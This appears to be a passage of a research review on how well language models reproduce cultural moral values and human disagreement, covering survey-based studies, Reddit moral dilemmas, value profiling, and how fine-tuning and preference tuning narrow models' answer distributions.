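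Mohammadi's team counted a refusal or a "don't know" as 0, the middle of the scale, which adds some further uncertainty. If 30% of a country's respondents refuse to answer about homosexuality and the rest average −0.9, the country's score becomes −0.63. A model that correctly answers −0.9 is marked wrong, and this happens most in countries where people are reluctant to discuss the topic.

*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, also found that models matched Western countries best. Many older or smaller models had correlations near zero or below, while advanced models tuned to follow instructions did much better. Newer models may therefore be more accurate everywhere and still leave a gap between regions.

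### The case against placing models on a cultural map

Other studies ask models for their own answers instead of a named country's, then look for the country with the most similar answers. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) argue in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* that these matches are much less precise than they appear.

The Inglehart-Welzel cultural map turns answers to ten survey questions into two coordinates, one running from survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values. In 2024, Tao and colleagues found that five OpenAI models fell near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the map, and attributed this to the models' training text. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, and compared them with 88 countries. Ten of the 12 models could be placed on the map, all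 in its self-expressive half.

Nguyen and Ahmad then asked how much each model's answers varied for reasons that have nothing to do with culture. They repeated one prompt ten times with different random settings, and separately tried 30 wordings in neutral, friendly and combative tones. For each model and question, they calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeats + spread over wordings) / spread between models

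Each spread is a standard deviation. If a model's answers vary by 0.5 points over repeats and 0.7 over wordings, and different models' average answers vary by 1.0, the ratio is (0.5 + 0.7) / 1.0 = 1.2. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%). Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings. GPT-4o, a large commercial model, was also unstable, with a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions.

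Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any wording, and AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic speakers, refused the question about national pride, so neither could be placed on the map. The questions that models refuse are often the ones that best separate cultures, so the missing answers can't be treated as random gaps in the data.

Small changes in wording can affect the results. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God", the question's typical noise ratio was 1.45, compared with 0.95 when they asked how important God is. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral choices could change when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments can't be upheld.

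Nguyen and Ahmad also dispute the training-text explanation. If it were right, models trained on Arabic or Chinese text should move towards Arab countries or China. But the Arabic model AceGPT could not be placed, and the three Chinese Qwen models were all on the self-expressive side. They conclude that the Western placement is established only for a short survey in English, and that other languages, longer conversations or different questions might change the result.

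The objection is strong against the claim that a particular model is closer to Sweden than to Canada, but much weaker against the models' general placement among Western countries. This is partly because the ratio's denominator is the spread between models, not between countries, so a question fails more easily when the models agree with each other. Suppose that all the models rate homosexuality between 8 and 10 on the justifiability scale, with a spread between models of 0.8 and a combined noise of 1.0. The ratio is 1.25, so the question fails the test, even though every model is far from a country that averages 2.

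Adding the two kinds of noise also makes failures more common. If each is 0.6 and the spread between models is 1.0, the ratio is 1.2. The usual formula for combining independent sources of noise, √(0.6² + 0.6²), gives 0.85, which would pass. Nguyen and Ahmad call their version conservative, but it is conservative only in that it makes it harder for an answer to count as reliable. The 42% would probably be lower with the usual formula.

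The evidence against the training-text explanation isn't decisive. Nguyen and Ahmad asked all the models their questions in English, including the Arabic and Chinese ones, and they accept that the answers might differ in Arabic or Chinese. A model's refusal to discuss national pride is also very weak evidence of which text shaped its values.

The objection applies less to Zewail and colleagues' results. They asked for estimates about named countries, which can be checked against survey answers, and found a similar pattern with two questionnaires and in several languages. But repeating the same question ten times reduces random variation between answers, not the effect of the wording. Mohammadi's team found that the way an answer is obtained also matters a lot for this kind of estimate. Scores stated after some reasoning correlated more strongly with survey results than scores calculated from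 word probabilities, by 0.10 on average for the World Values Survey and 0.17 for the Pew survey. The larger difference is not far below the regional gap of 0.21.

### Whether the prompt's language helps

If models learn values from text, a prompt in Arabic might draw out the values in Arabic text, but the evidence conflicts. *EvalMORAAL*, which used only English prompts, cites work by AlKhamissi and colleagues that found better cultural alignment when researchers prompted models in a country's dominant language. In the study of hateful memes described earlier, instructions in the meme's language also reduced the models' lean towards Western norms. However, Nguyen and Ahmad cite work by Naous and colleagues, who found that models fell back on Western cultural references even in Arabic. Zewail's local-language test is consistent with that finding.

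Vicario and colleagues ran the most detailed test of moral judgments. They asked GPT-4o mini 13 questions about whether acts can be justified, using the languages in which the World Values Survey and its European counterpart had been conducted in each country. Their added instructions did not name a country, so the language was the main clue to where a question came from. They asked each question ten times per language and weighted each language by the share of the country's respondents who had answered in it. Nigeria's score, for example, combined answers in English (55%), Hausa (28%), Yoruba (14%) and Igbo (3%).

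The language changed the answers substantially, but answers in languages from the same family were not consistently similar. The answers still matched Western countries best. This may explain part of the conflict in the evidence, since switching languages can change a model's answers without bringing them closer to the views of the people who speak the new language.

GPT-4o mini's answers differed less between Western and non-Western countries than people's did, though not on every topic. The model condemned tax cheating, bribery and similar acts almost equally in every language. Its answers on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex clustered around the range found in Western countries. But its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's did, perhaps because the phrase suggests different things in different languages.

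Language is also a crude stand-in for a country. Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Peru all received the same score because their surveys were entirely in Spanish. Egypt, Iraq, Jordan and Morocco likewise shared a score because theirs were entirely in Arabic. The same English answers made up 86% of Kenya's score and all of Australia's. Some of the error outside the West must therefore come from the method, and even a model with perfect knowledge of Kenya and Australia could not avoid it. A company that infers local norms from the language of a post has the same problem.

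### From a national average to a label

A national average can be accurate but describe hardly anyone's view. If half a country's people rate divorce 1 out of 10 and the other half rate it 10, a model that outputs the average of 5.5 misses the disagreement. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that national averages hide differences between cities and villages, generations, and majorities and minorities. This seriously limits their use for labelling, because Davani's team found that individual differences explained far more of the variation in offensiveness ratings than country did.

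Errors about a country's values may also have little effect on some labels. In the same 21-country study, people's care and purity scores were only weakly related to their offensiveness ratings. If that relation held for a model's estimates, placing a country half a point too low on purity would lower its expected offensiveness ratings by about 0.025 points, and the same error on care would lower them by 0.07 points.

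The effect is probably larger when the label is close to the survey question, as when someone asks a model whether a story about divorce describes something wrong. The best group of models in *EvalMORAAL* had an average error of 0.22 for divorce and 0.31 for homosexuality, or about 1.0 and 1.4 points on the World Values Survey's original ten-point scale. Errors of that size could easily reverse a "wrong" or "not wrong" label in a country where opinion is evenly divided, but would rarely matter where nearly everyone agrees.

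Labelling also requires interpreting a text. A survey respondent reads "divorce" and gives a number, while an annotator has to work out whether a post is a joke, whom it is aimed at and what a local insult means. A model could memorize every survey average and still miss an insult that any Singaporean would recognize. It could also estimate a country's values badly and label most posts correctly, because most posts are clear-cut. Estimating how a group would label a particular text therefore needs its own test.

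Where good survey data exist, it may be better to give them to the model than to rely on what it learned in training. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, a study of 125 countries, found that the accuracy of models' estimates depended almost entirely on a single figure supplied to them. This is encouraging for countries with recent surveys, but it helps much less with countries that pollsters rarely survey, which are often also scarce in the training text.

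## Moral dilemmas on which people disagree

Some online forums collect dozens of verdicts on the same quarrel. These verdicts show how far people disagree about a particular case, which a national average can't, so researchers use them to check whether a model's answers are as divided as people's.

The best-known forum of this kind is r/AmItheAsshole, a section of Reddit where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Commenters tag their replies to show whether they blame the writer, the other side, everyone or no one, or need more information. After 18 hours, a program takes the tag in the highest-scored comment as the official verdict, according to *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022). Using only this verdict discards even more disagreement than a majority vote, so Russo and colleagues kept the individual verdicts.

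### 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts

Russo's team collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and kept the replies that blamed either the writer or the other side. They had GPT-4o mini retell each post without the forum's language, because models may have memorized old threads and tend to favor whoever tells the story. On the original posts, models' answers were close to the commenters' when more than 90% of commenters supported the writer, but much further away when more than 90% blamed the writer. After the rewriting, the models did about equally well in both cases.

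GPT-4o mini also checked each retelling three times for signs that it came from the forum, and the team kept only the 7.2% in which the model found none. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, or about 32 each. In one dilemma, a 20-year-old supervisor files a disciplinary report on her 16-year-old sister, a new cashier, for breaking a rule the girl had never heard of.

Ten models from six families, none newer than OpenAI's o3-mini, judged whether the behaviour was acceptable and gave a short reason. Each model answered as many times as there were human verdicts.

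The share gap here is the difference between the proportion of people who called an act acceptable and the proportion of model answers that did. It averaged 0.25 for OpenAI's models and 0.28 for Anthropic's Claude models, and was larger for most of the others. A panel that drew each answer from a randomly chosen model had the smallest gap, at 0.22. On the dilemmas that split people almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for the panel.

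### How large a gap to expect

An average gap of 0.25 is hard to interpret without a comparison. The dilemmas are spread evenly across levels of human consensus, with about 324 in each band, so the average gap is easy to estimate for some very simple annotators. The table shows estimates for an annotator that always gives the commenters' majority verdict, one that splits its answers exactly in half, and a second random group of 32 people from the same population.

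| Share of commenters who agree | Always the majority verdict | Always half and half | Another 32 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 60–70% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 70–80% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 80–90% | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 90–100% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Both crude annotators average 0.25, the same as OpenAI's models, so the average doesn't show whether a model reads every dilemma as most people do or effectively tosses a coin.

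The results for each level of consensus are more useful. Models did well where people agreed, so they were not answering at random. On evenly split dilemmas, the gap was 0.34. A model that always gave the majority answer would have a gap of 0.45, so the models sometimes varied their answers. Their gap was still more than three times the gap expected from another group of people.

Russo and colleagues emphasize that the match worsens as people disagree more. Much of this decline follows from arithmetic, because any annotator who gives one firm answer per dilemma will show it too. As with the story morals, the comparison is between many people and one model, so it is weak evidence that a model is more rigid than one person.

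The panel scored better for a similar reason. Its share of "acceptable" answers is roughly the average of its members' shares, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. The ten models averaged 0.29 on their own.

### Repeated answers from one model

The spread of a model's answers also depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. Russo's team used a temperature of 1 for their main results. At 0, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer, the gap grew from 0.25 to 0.34 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.29 to 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A researcher can therefore make the same model's answers look more or less divided by changing only the temperature.

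van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured this spread on 200 other posts from the forum. They took 15 answers per post at a temperature of 0.4, with five possible verdicts. Label entropy averaged 0.043 for GPT-4.1 and 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so both nearly always repeated themselves. DeepSeek V3 varied more, at 0.157.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, cites a replication of the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom a driverless car should spare in an accident. The models chose the same way almost every time, while people's preferences were more graded. Preference tuning is one likely cause of this repetition. When asked, a model that repeats one verdict may still be able to estimate how people would split.

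### Giving the models a persona

Perhaps the models' answers vary too little because the prompts don't specify who is judging. To test this, Russo's team told the models to answer as forum users, with ages and genders sampled to match those that users had disclosed. With these personas, the gap was 0.29, worse than for OpenAI's models without a persona.

Few commenters disclose their age or gender, so the team also inferred profiles from where people had posted. An existing index scores Reddit communities from −1 to +1 on age, gender and political leaning, and each person's score is the average over their comments:

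score = Σ (comments in a community × that community's score) / total comments

A positive politics score means conservative. Someone with 30 comments in a community that scores +0.5 and 10 in one that scores −0.3 would get (30 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.3) / 40 = 0.3. Giving the model these three numbers in the prompt, with an explanation of them, lowered the gap only slightly, to 0.27.

These results fit the earlier evidence that demographic traits explain little of how people label moral content. Russo and colleagues compared the whole set of persona answers with the whole set of comments, so their results can't show whether a model would answer accurately as, for example, a 30-year-old woman. A model could get each group wrong and still produce a realistic overall split, or the reverse.

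### Problems with the human side

The commenters are a narrow group. In a survey of the forum's subscribers reported by Vice, 63% identified as female and just under 70% had never married, although many of the disputes are about marriages. The forum is in English, and Russo and colleagues accept that it probably reflects Anglo-American norms. A model whose judgments differ from those of these commenters might be closer to some other population.

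The commenters can also read each other's verdicts. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, had 2,159 people judge dilemmas from the same forum and then told some of them how commenters had split. In 15.9% of judgments, those who were told changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in a control group. The figure was 27.3% among participants who learned that they were in the minority. If the same happens on Reddit, the threads are more one-sided than the same people's private opinions, and comparing models with the threads understates how much variety the models lose.

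The published paper reports that 63% of commenters' verdicts blamed the writer and 27% did not, while the 2025 preprint by Russo and colleagues has these figures the other way round. Both pairs add up to only 90%. The preprint's figures are more likely to be right, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva also describe the forum's verdicts as tilted towards clearing the writer. The preprint adds that when models settled on one answer for a divided dilemma, it was usually "acceptable". If the preprint's figures are right, the models defaulted to the more common human verdict.

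Another problem is that the models judged the retellings, while the commenters had judged the originals. Russo's team tested whether 100 people understood both versions the same way, and 86% to 92% of answers about the retellings matched the most common answer about the originals. But readers can agree about who did what and still assign blame differently when the tone changes. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests on 2,939 posts, retelling a story in the third person changed 27.3% of models' verdicts. Trivial edits changed only 7.5%, about the same share as repeating the question unchanged.

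However, the rewriting probably explains little of the gap on divided dilemmas. When people split evenly, a model that always gives the same answer is 0.5 away from them whichever answer it gives. When 90% of people agree, reversing the model's verdict would raise the gap from 0.1 to 0.9, but models matched people well on those dilemmas.

### Ten values and sixty

The dataset contains both verdicts and the reasons given for them. To compare the reasons, Russo's team used a model-based classifier called Value Kaleidoscope to extract the values mentioned in every human and model explanation. It found 3,783 different expressions, such as "emotional well-being of your brother". Software grouped these into 73 clusters, GPT-4o mini named the clusters, and five people reorganized them into 60 values.

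The ten values each group cited most made up 81.6% of mentions for models and 35.2% for people. Nine of the ten were the same for both groups, so models rarely cited anything that people would find strange. But models cited these values much more often than people did, especially autonomy (22.3% of mentions, against 5.5% for people), care (12.7% against 3.9%) and well-being (10.9% against 2.2%).

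This is clear evidence of narrowing, but the size of the difference is less certain. The list treats care, compassion, nurturing, welfare and well-being as separate values, so a comment telling someone to look after a struggling brother could be filed under any of them, depending on its wording. People vary their wording more than models, which tend to repeat stock phrases, so some of the apparent variety in human values may only reflect word choice. The automatic clusters also overlapped heavily, with a separation score of 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although the human reviewers then improved them.

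The classifier may also be more reliable on model prose than on Reddit comments, as GPT-4o seemed to be with Wu and Piper's story morals. People could check this by extracting the values from a few hundred explanations of each kind themselves.

The difference is smaller on a second measure, the label entropy of the values cited for each dilemma, which averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. This difference was largest where people disagreed most.

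### Sampling values from people

Russo and colleagues also propose a remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, which gives the model a different set of human priorities each time it answers. It works as follows:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in all the human explanations.
2. Estimate a separate mix of values for each topic, such as money or family.
3. For each dilemma, draw as many value profiles from its topic's mix as there were human verdicts. A profile might contain three values with weights that add up to 1.
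4. Ask the model to judge the dilemma according to each profile in turn.

The second step uses a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to 1:

topic's mix ~ Dirichlet(α × overall mix)

The number α controls how much a topic's mix can differ from the overall mix. If autonomy's overall share is 5.5%, its share varies between topics with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points when α is 10, and about 3 points when α is 50.

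With α at 10, the average share gap fell from the panel's 0.22 to 0.08, about what another group of 32 people would score. The ten most common values made up 51.3% of the models' mentions, down from 81.6%. On 300 new dilemmas from the same forum, the gap fell from 0.24 to 0.11. The new dilemmas give a better estimate of the method's accuracy, because the human values came from the original dilemmas and an α of 10 had worked best on them.

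Although a profile contains no information about how people judged the particular dilemma, this still works, probably because changing the priorities changes the verdict in close cases but not in clear ones. For example, if a man refuses to pay for his brother's degree, a model told to value family may judge him to be in the wrong, and one told to value self-reliance may not. Both would judge him to be in the wrong if he stole from his brother.

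The source of the profiles also matters, since profiles based on the six moral foundations brought no improvement. With other values of α, the gap was between 0.12 and 0.18. A useful further test would draw profiles from the same 60 values but assign those values arbitrary frequencies. If that worked equally well, the gain would come from varying the instructions, with little contribution from human priorities.

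On the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell to 0.05, which looks too good because a second group of real people would be expected to have a gap of about 0.10. A model that split its answers exactly in half on all of these dilemmas would also have a gap of 0.05, even though its answers would not show which side had the majority.

The method also needs thousands of human explanations up front. That may be acceptable for a researcher who has already collected them and wants to label more posts from the same forum. Someone labeling disputes for readers in Lagos would first have to ask people there for their reasons, and nobody has tested whether profiles from one population work for another.

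A person who asks for advice usually sees one answer, so Russo's team also tested a version that merges several profiles into a single explanation. A hundred people compared it with ordinary model explanations. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 0.35 points higher for reflecting several perspectives, but they preferred it overall in 51.6% of comparisons. Russo and colleagues report this preference as significant, although with about 500 comparisons, a simple test would not distinguish it from an even split.

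### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can also match people's verdicts while giving different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested this on 500 short items from ETHICS, an established set of moral questions. The items cover everyday wrongdoing, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and character. Three people and seven models labelled each item and gave their reasons.

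Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority label on 88% to 89% of the items, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88.1% of the time. Comparing these rates slightly overstates how reliable the models are relative to a person, because a majority label is easier to match than an individual's. If three annotators agree in pairs 88.1% of the time on yes-or-no questions, each matches the majority about 94% of the time on average, partly because their own vote counts towards it.

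For the reasons, annotators could choose several of ten moral principles, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises, telling the truth and showing respect. Machidon's team measured how much two sets of choices overlapped:

overlap = principles that both chose / principles that either chose

If one person cites harm and respect and another cites harm and promise-keeping, the overlap is 1/3. For questions that allowed only one reason, the team used the share of pairs that chose the same reason.

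| Reasons compared | Among people | Among the three leading models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongdoing | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Main reason, duties and excuses | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Main reason, justice | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

The overlap between people and models, which Machidon and colleagues emphasize is low, is 0.350. This is not far below the 0.420 between two people, and it includes four open models that were often weaker. The larger difference is that the leading models resemble each other much more than people do. A panel of three leading models therefore offers a narrower range of reasons than a panel of three people.

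On everyday wrongdoing, the leading models also put more emphasis on respect, which made up 25.7% of the principles they cited and 18.4% of those people cited. People cited promises and truthfulness more often. A broken promise and a rude remark can both be "wrong", but the person who was promised something also had a claim to it.

### The stolen car at the toll booth

In one item, a person is asked whether they are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse, so a comparison of labels would count this as perfect agreement. But two of the three annotators said the excuse was irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong.

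Both reasons are understandable, since stealing a car is wrong and also has nothing to do with tolls. The difference would matter if the driver had said, "No because I borrowed this car." That excuse is just as irrelevant, but it involves no theft. An annotator who rejected the first excuse only because of the theft might accept the second, although the duty to pay hasn't changed. Machidon's team did not test such variations, so it's unclear whether the models would make this mistake. The models' stated reasons may not determine their labels.

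The pattern extends beyond this item. For duties and excuses, people's most common main reason was that the excuse was irrelevant (37.9%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

The human labels in this comparison come from only five people, all with a broadly Central European background. Three of them annotated each item, so two people can decide what counts as the human reason for the toll-booth answer. If one of the five used "irrelevant" unusually often, the human total could shift by several points. A wider pool might also agree on principles less than this one did (0.420), which would make the models look more like ordinary annotators. The models' similarity to each other is a firmer result because it doesn't depend on the annotators.

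### Whether models lack reasons or leave them out

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) found the same uniformity using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1) through respect for law and social order (stage 4) to universal principles (stage 6). They classified more than 600 answers by 13 models to six classic dilemmas and placed 86% in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for people. The average stage hardly changed from one dilemma to another.

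This study provides weaker evidence than the other two. Language models did the classifying, and the human figures are round numbers from earlier literature, so no group of people answered the same questions. One of the three prompts also told the models to answer as a moral philosopher. The result may mostly reflect a formal style of writing.

There is good evidence that models can produce a wider range of reasons when asked for them. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) used dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 simply discussed the dilemmas, they scored between 68% and 72% against these lists. When asked to write such lists themselves, they covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points. Across 11 models, points that only the models listed also outnumbered points that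 only the philosophers listed by 2.26 to 1.

The ratio makes those extra points look more impressive than they are. Nearly half concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more points of their own than the models. The coverage test also seems lenient, because Llama 3.2, a model small enough to run on a phone, scored 81.2%.

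Even so, the higher coverage makes it unlikely that the narrow range of reasons in Russo's study comes mainly from gaps in what the models learned. A model annotator asked for one verdict and a brief reason will tend to choose the most obvious consideration, even if it could have listed a dozen others. Asking for the full list first is an easy way to recover some of the missing reasons, though it can't show how many people would consider each one decisive.

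## How preference tuning narrows a model's answers

To build a chatbot, developers first train a base model only to predict the next word. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns to produce the answers that human or model judges prefer.

A base model's training favours preserving disagreement. If 60% of the people who write about an act call it wrong and 40% don't, the most accurate predictions assign those answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. Preference tuning instead aims to make each answer score as high as possible, and the best way to do that is usually to give the more popular answer nearly every time.

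### From a 60/40 split to 98/2

Preference tuning usually begins with judges who compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The standard formula linking scores to comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that a judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If 60% of judges prefer A, the gap between the two scores is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

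The developers then adjust the language model to maximise:

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started. The number β sets the size of the penalty for this movement. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point, even when moving further would increase its reward.

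With only two answers, it takes one step to find the best solution. If q is the starting probability of answer A and p is its probability after tuning, the quantity to maximise is:

p × r(A) + (1 − p) × r(B) − β × [p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))]

This is highest where its slope with respect to p is zero, which gives:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(q / (1 − q)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

The same rule for any number of answers is:

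tuned probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The table shows what happens to answer B, which 40% of the judges prefer.

| β | Share of B after tuning, from a 50/50 start | Share of B after tuning, from a 60/40 start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 1% |

If the model starts out equally likely to answer A or B, its odds of answering A after tuning are 1.5 to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the model matches the judges' 60–40 split. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model answers A 98% of the time even though 40% of the judges prefer B.

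The last column is closer to real practice, because a base model usually already leans somewhat the way the public does. If it starts at 60/40 and the judges also split 60/40, tuning adds the majority's preference a second time, and B's share falls below 40% even at β = 1.

These figures describe the exact optimum, which real training only approaches. They also assume that judges compared the two answers, but judges mostly compare long chat replies, and few ever choose between the bare labels "wrong" and "not wrong". Any narrowing of a model's labels is therefore largely a side effect, and only experiments can show how large it is.

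### What reward models do with a split vote

The calculation also assumes that the reward model gives a small score gap to a pair of answers that divided the judges. That won't happen if developers keep only the majority label for each pair, because a 60/40 split for A then looks the same as a unanimous vote for A. The best-fitting gap is then as large as the reward model can make it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested this on two datasets of paired answers, one with four annotators per pair and the other with three to five. One of their reward models, trained on combined ratings of helpfulness on a five-point scale, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one and 0.86 points apart when most annotators called the pair a tie. When annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was 1.34 points. The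 model therefore scored pairs with strong disagreement more like pairs with agreement than like ties.

Training on every annotator's label did not fix this. It made the reward models less confident about all pairs, including those on which people agreed. When the researchers used the size of the score gap to pick out the pairs that had strongly divided annotators, the standard reward models had AUROCs of 0.40 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. This is partly because one score per answer can't distinguish a pair that splits people from a pair that leaves them indifferent, since both should have a gap near zero.

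Language models that act as judges have the same weakness. In one of the datasets, a model judge picked a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 76.0% of those on which they strongly disagreed. Similarly, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 25 human judgments per example, found that reward models and model judges matched human ratings less well when annotators' tastes differed, even if the answers were of similar overall quality.

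Zhang, Wang and colleagues also built reward models that predict an average score and a spread for each answer. On the dataset with four annotators per pair, these models predicted people's preferences about as accurately as the standard method (66.4% against 66.3%) and raised the AUROC for spotting divisive pairs from 0.46 to 0.62. Developers could use such a model to remove those pairs or treat them differently. The researchers did not tune a language model this way, so it's unclear how much variety in answers this would preserve. Most of the disagreements in their data concerned length, formatting or vague requests, and only a minority involved anything like a moral judgment.

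### Typicality bias

Judges may also prefer text simply because it sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it is a basic cause of mode collapse. They write the reward as the answer's true quality plus a bonus for being typical:

reward = true quality + α × ln(starting probability)

The starting probability serves as the measure of typicality, because a base model gives high probabilities to the sort of text it has seen most often. Putting this reward into the solution above gives:

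tuned probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and only the power matters. Any α above zero makes the power greater than one, which raises large probabilities and lowers small ones. With α and β both at 0.1, the power is 2, and an answer that starts at 40%, against 60% for the alternative, falls to 31% (0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²)). With α at 0.4 and β unchanged, the power is 5 and the answer falls to 12%. The judges' mild preference for the familiar is enough to make a common answer rare, even though they consider neither answer better.

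Zhang and Yu's team measured the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The more typical answer often got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. An answer's chance of winning was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when its typicality relative to its rival was one standard deviation above average than when it was one standard deviation below. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one 54% to 62% of the time, although GPT-4 had supplied the preferences in one of them.

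This is good evidence that judges favour typical text, but weaker evidence of why they do. Clear, well-organised writing is also easier for a base model to predict, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text may be a reasonable preference for clarity.

The 0.57 estimate also can't go straight into the formula, because it uses the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With β at 0.1, ignoring this difference would give a power of 6.7 and cut a 40% answer to about 6%. For an answer of 100 tokens, the correct power would be about 1.06. That is a much weaker effect, though it can still matter because the probabilities of two long texts may differ by an enormous factor. The two measures are nearly the same for a one-word label, but the estimate comes from full chat replies, and judges may not have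 the same preference when choosing between "wrong" and "not wrong".

Supervised fine-tuning also narrows a model's answers. Zhang and Yu's team measured the variety of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model after successive stages of training. The base model scored 45.4% on a scale where 100% is the most varied. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after preference tuning. About 70% of the loss came before preference tuning, so typicality bias in preference data can't explain that part.

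The chat format may contribute too. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating the user's turn from the model's make answers to open-ended prompts more alike, even at high sampling temperatures.

### Base and tuned models compared with people

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison of base models and their tuned versions, using multiple-choice survey questions about global issues and personality. It measured how far the models' answers were from people's using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when each option gets the same share of answers in both sets.

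For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 before tuning to 0.53 after it, and the distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.40 to 0.55. Google's Gemma changed in much the same way. The one exception was GPT-3 on the personality questions, but the researchers weren't sure that the two versions they compared were a base model and its tuned successor. The base models didn't match the public well either. American and Japanese answers were only 0.26 apart, and every base model was further than that from both.

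Newer work has traced the effect through each stage of training. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to pick answers at random in stated proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They repeated each request 200 times and compared the results with the target using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the share gaps for all the answers. With two answers, this equals the share gap for either one.

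| Model family | Average error, base model | Average error, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The tuned Mistral and Qwen models had an error of 0.30 on the 70/30 task, which is what a model gets by always answering A. The tuned Llama was an exception on this task, with an error of 0.02, lower than its base model's 0.15.

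For OLMo 2, whose developers released the model from every stage of training, the average error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference tuning and 0.44 after a final stage that rewards answers a program can check. Further training alone does not seem to be the cause, because a version of Qwen2.5 trained on much more code, but not to follow instructions, had an error of 0.17, slightly lower than that of its base model. Jang and colleagues also scaled the change that tuning makes to a model's weights up and down, and found that the error grew with the size of the change.

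Mistral's developers describe its tuning as supervised fine-tuning only, yet its answers narrowed more than Llama's. Given this and the Tulu results, "preference tuning" is too specific a name for the cause. The derivation explains why preference tuning narrows answers, but training a model to imitate a single polished answer per prompt apparently narrows them too.

Raising the temperature may not undo this narrowing. A model gives each option a raw score, and the log of the odds between two options is the gap between their scores divided by the temperature. On some of Jang's tasks, GPT-4o's top two options were more than 14 points apart. To turn a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split, the temperature would have to be 14 / ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 17, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

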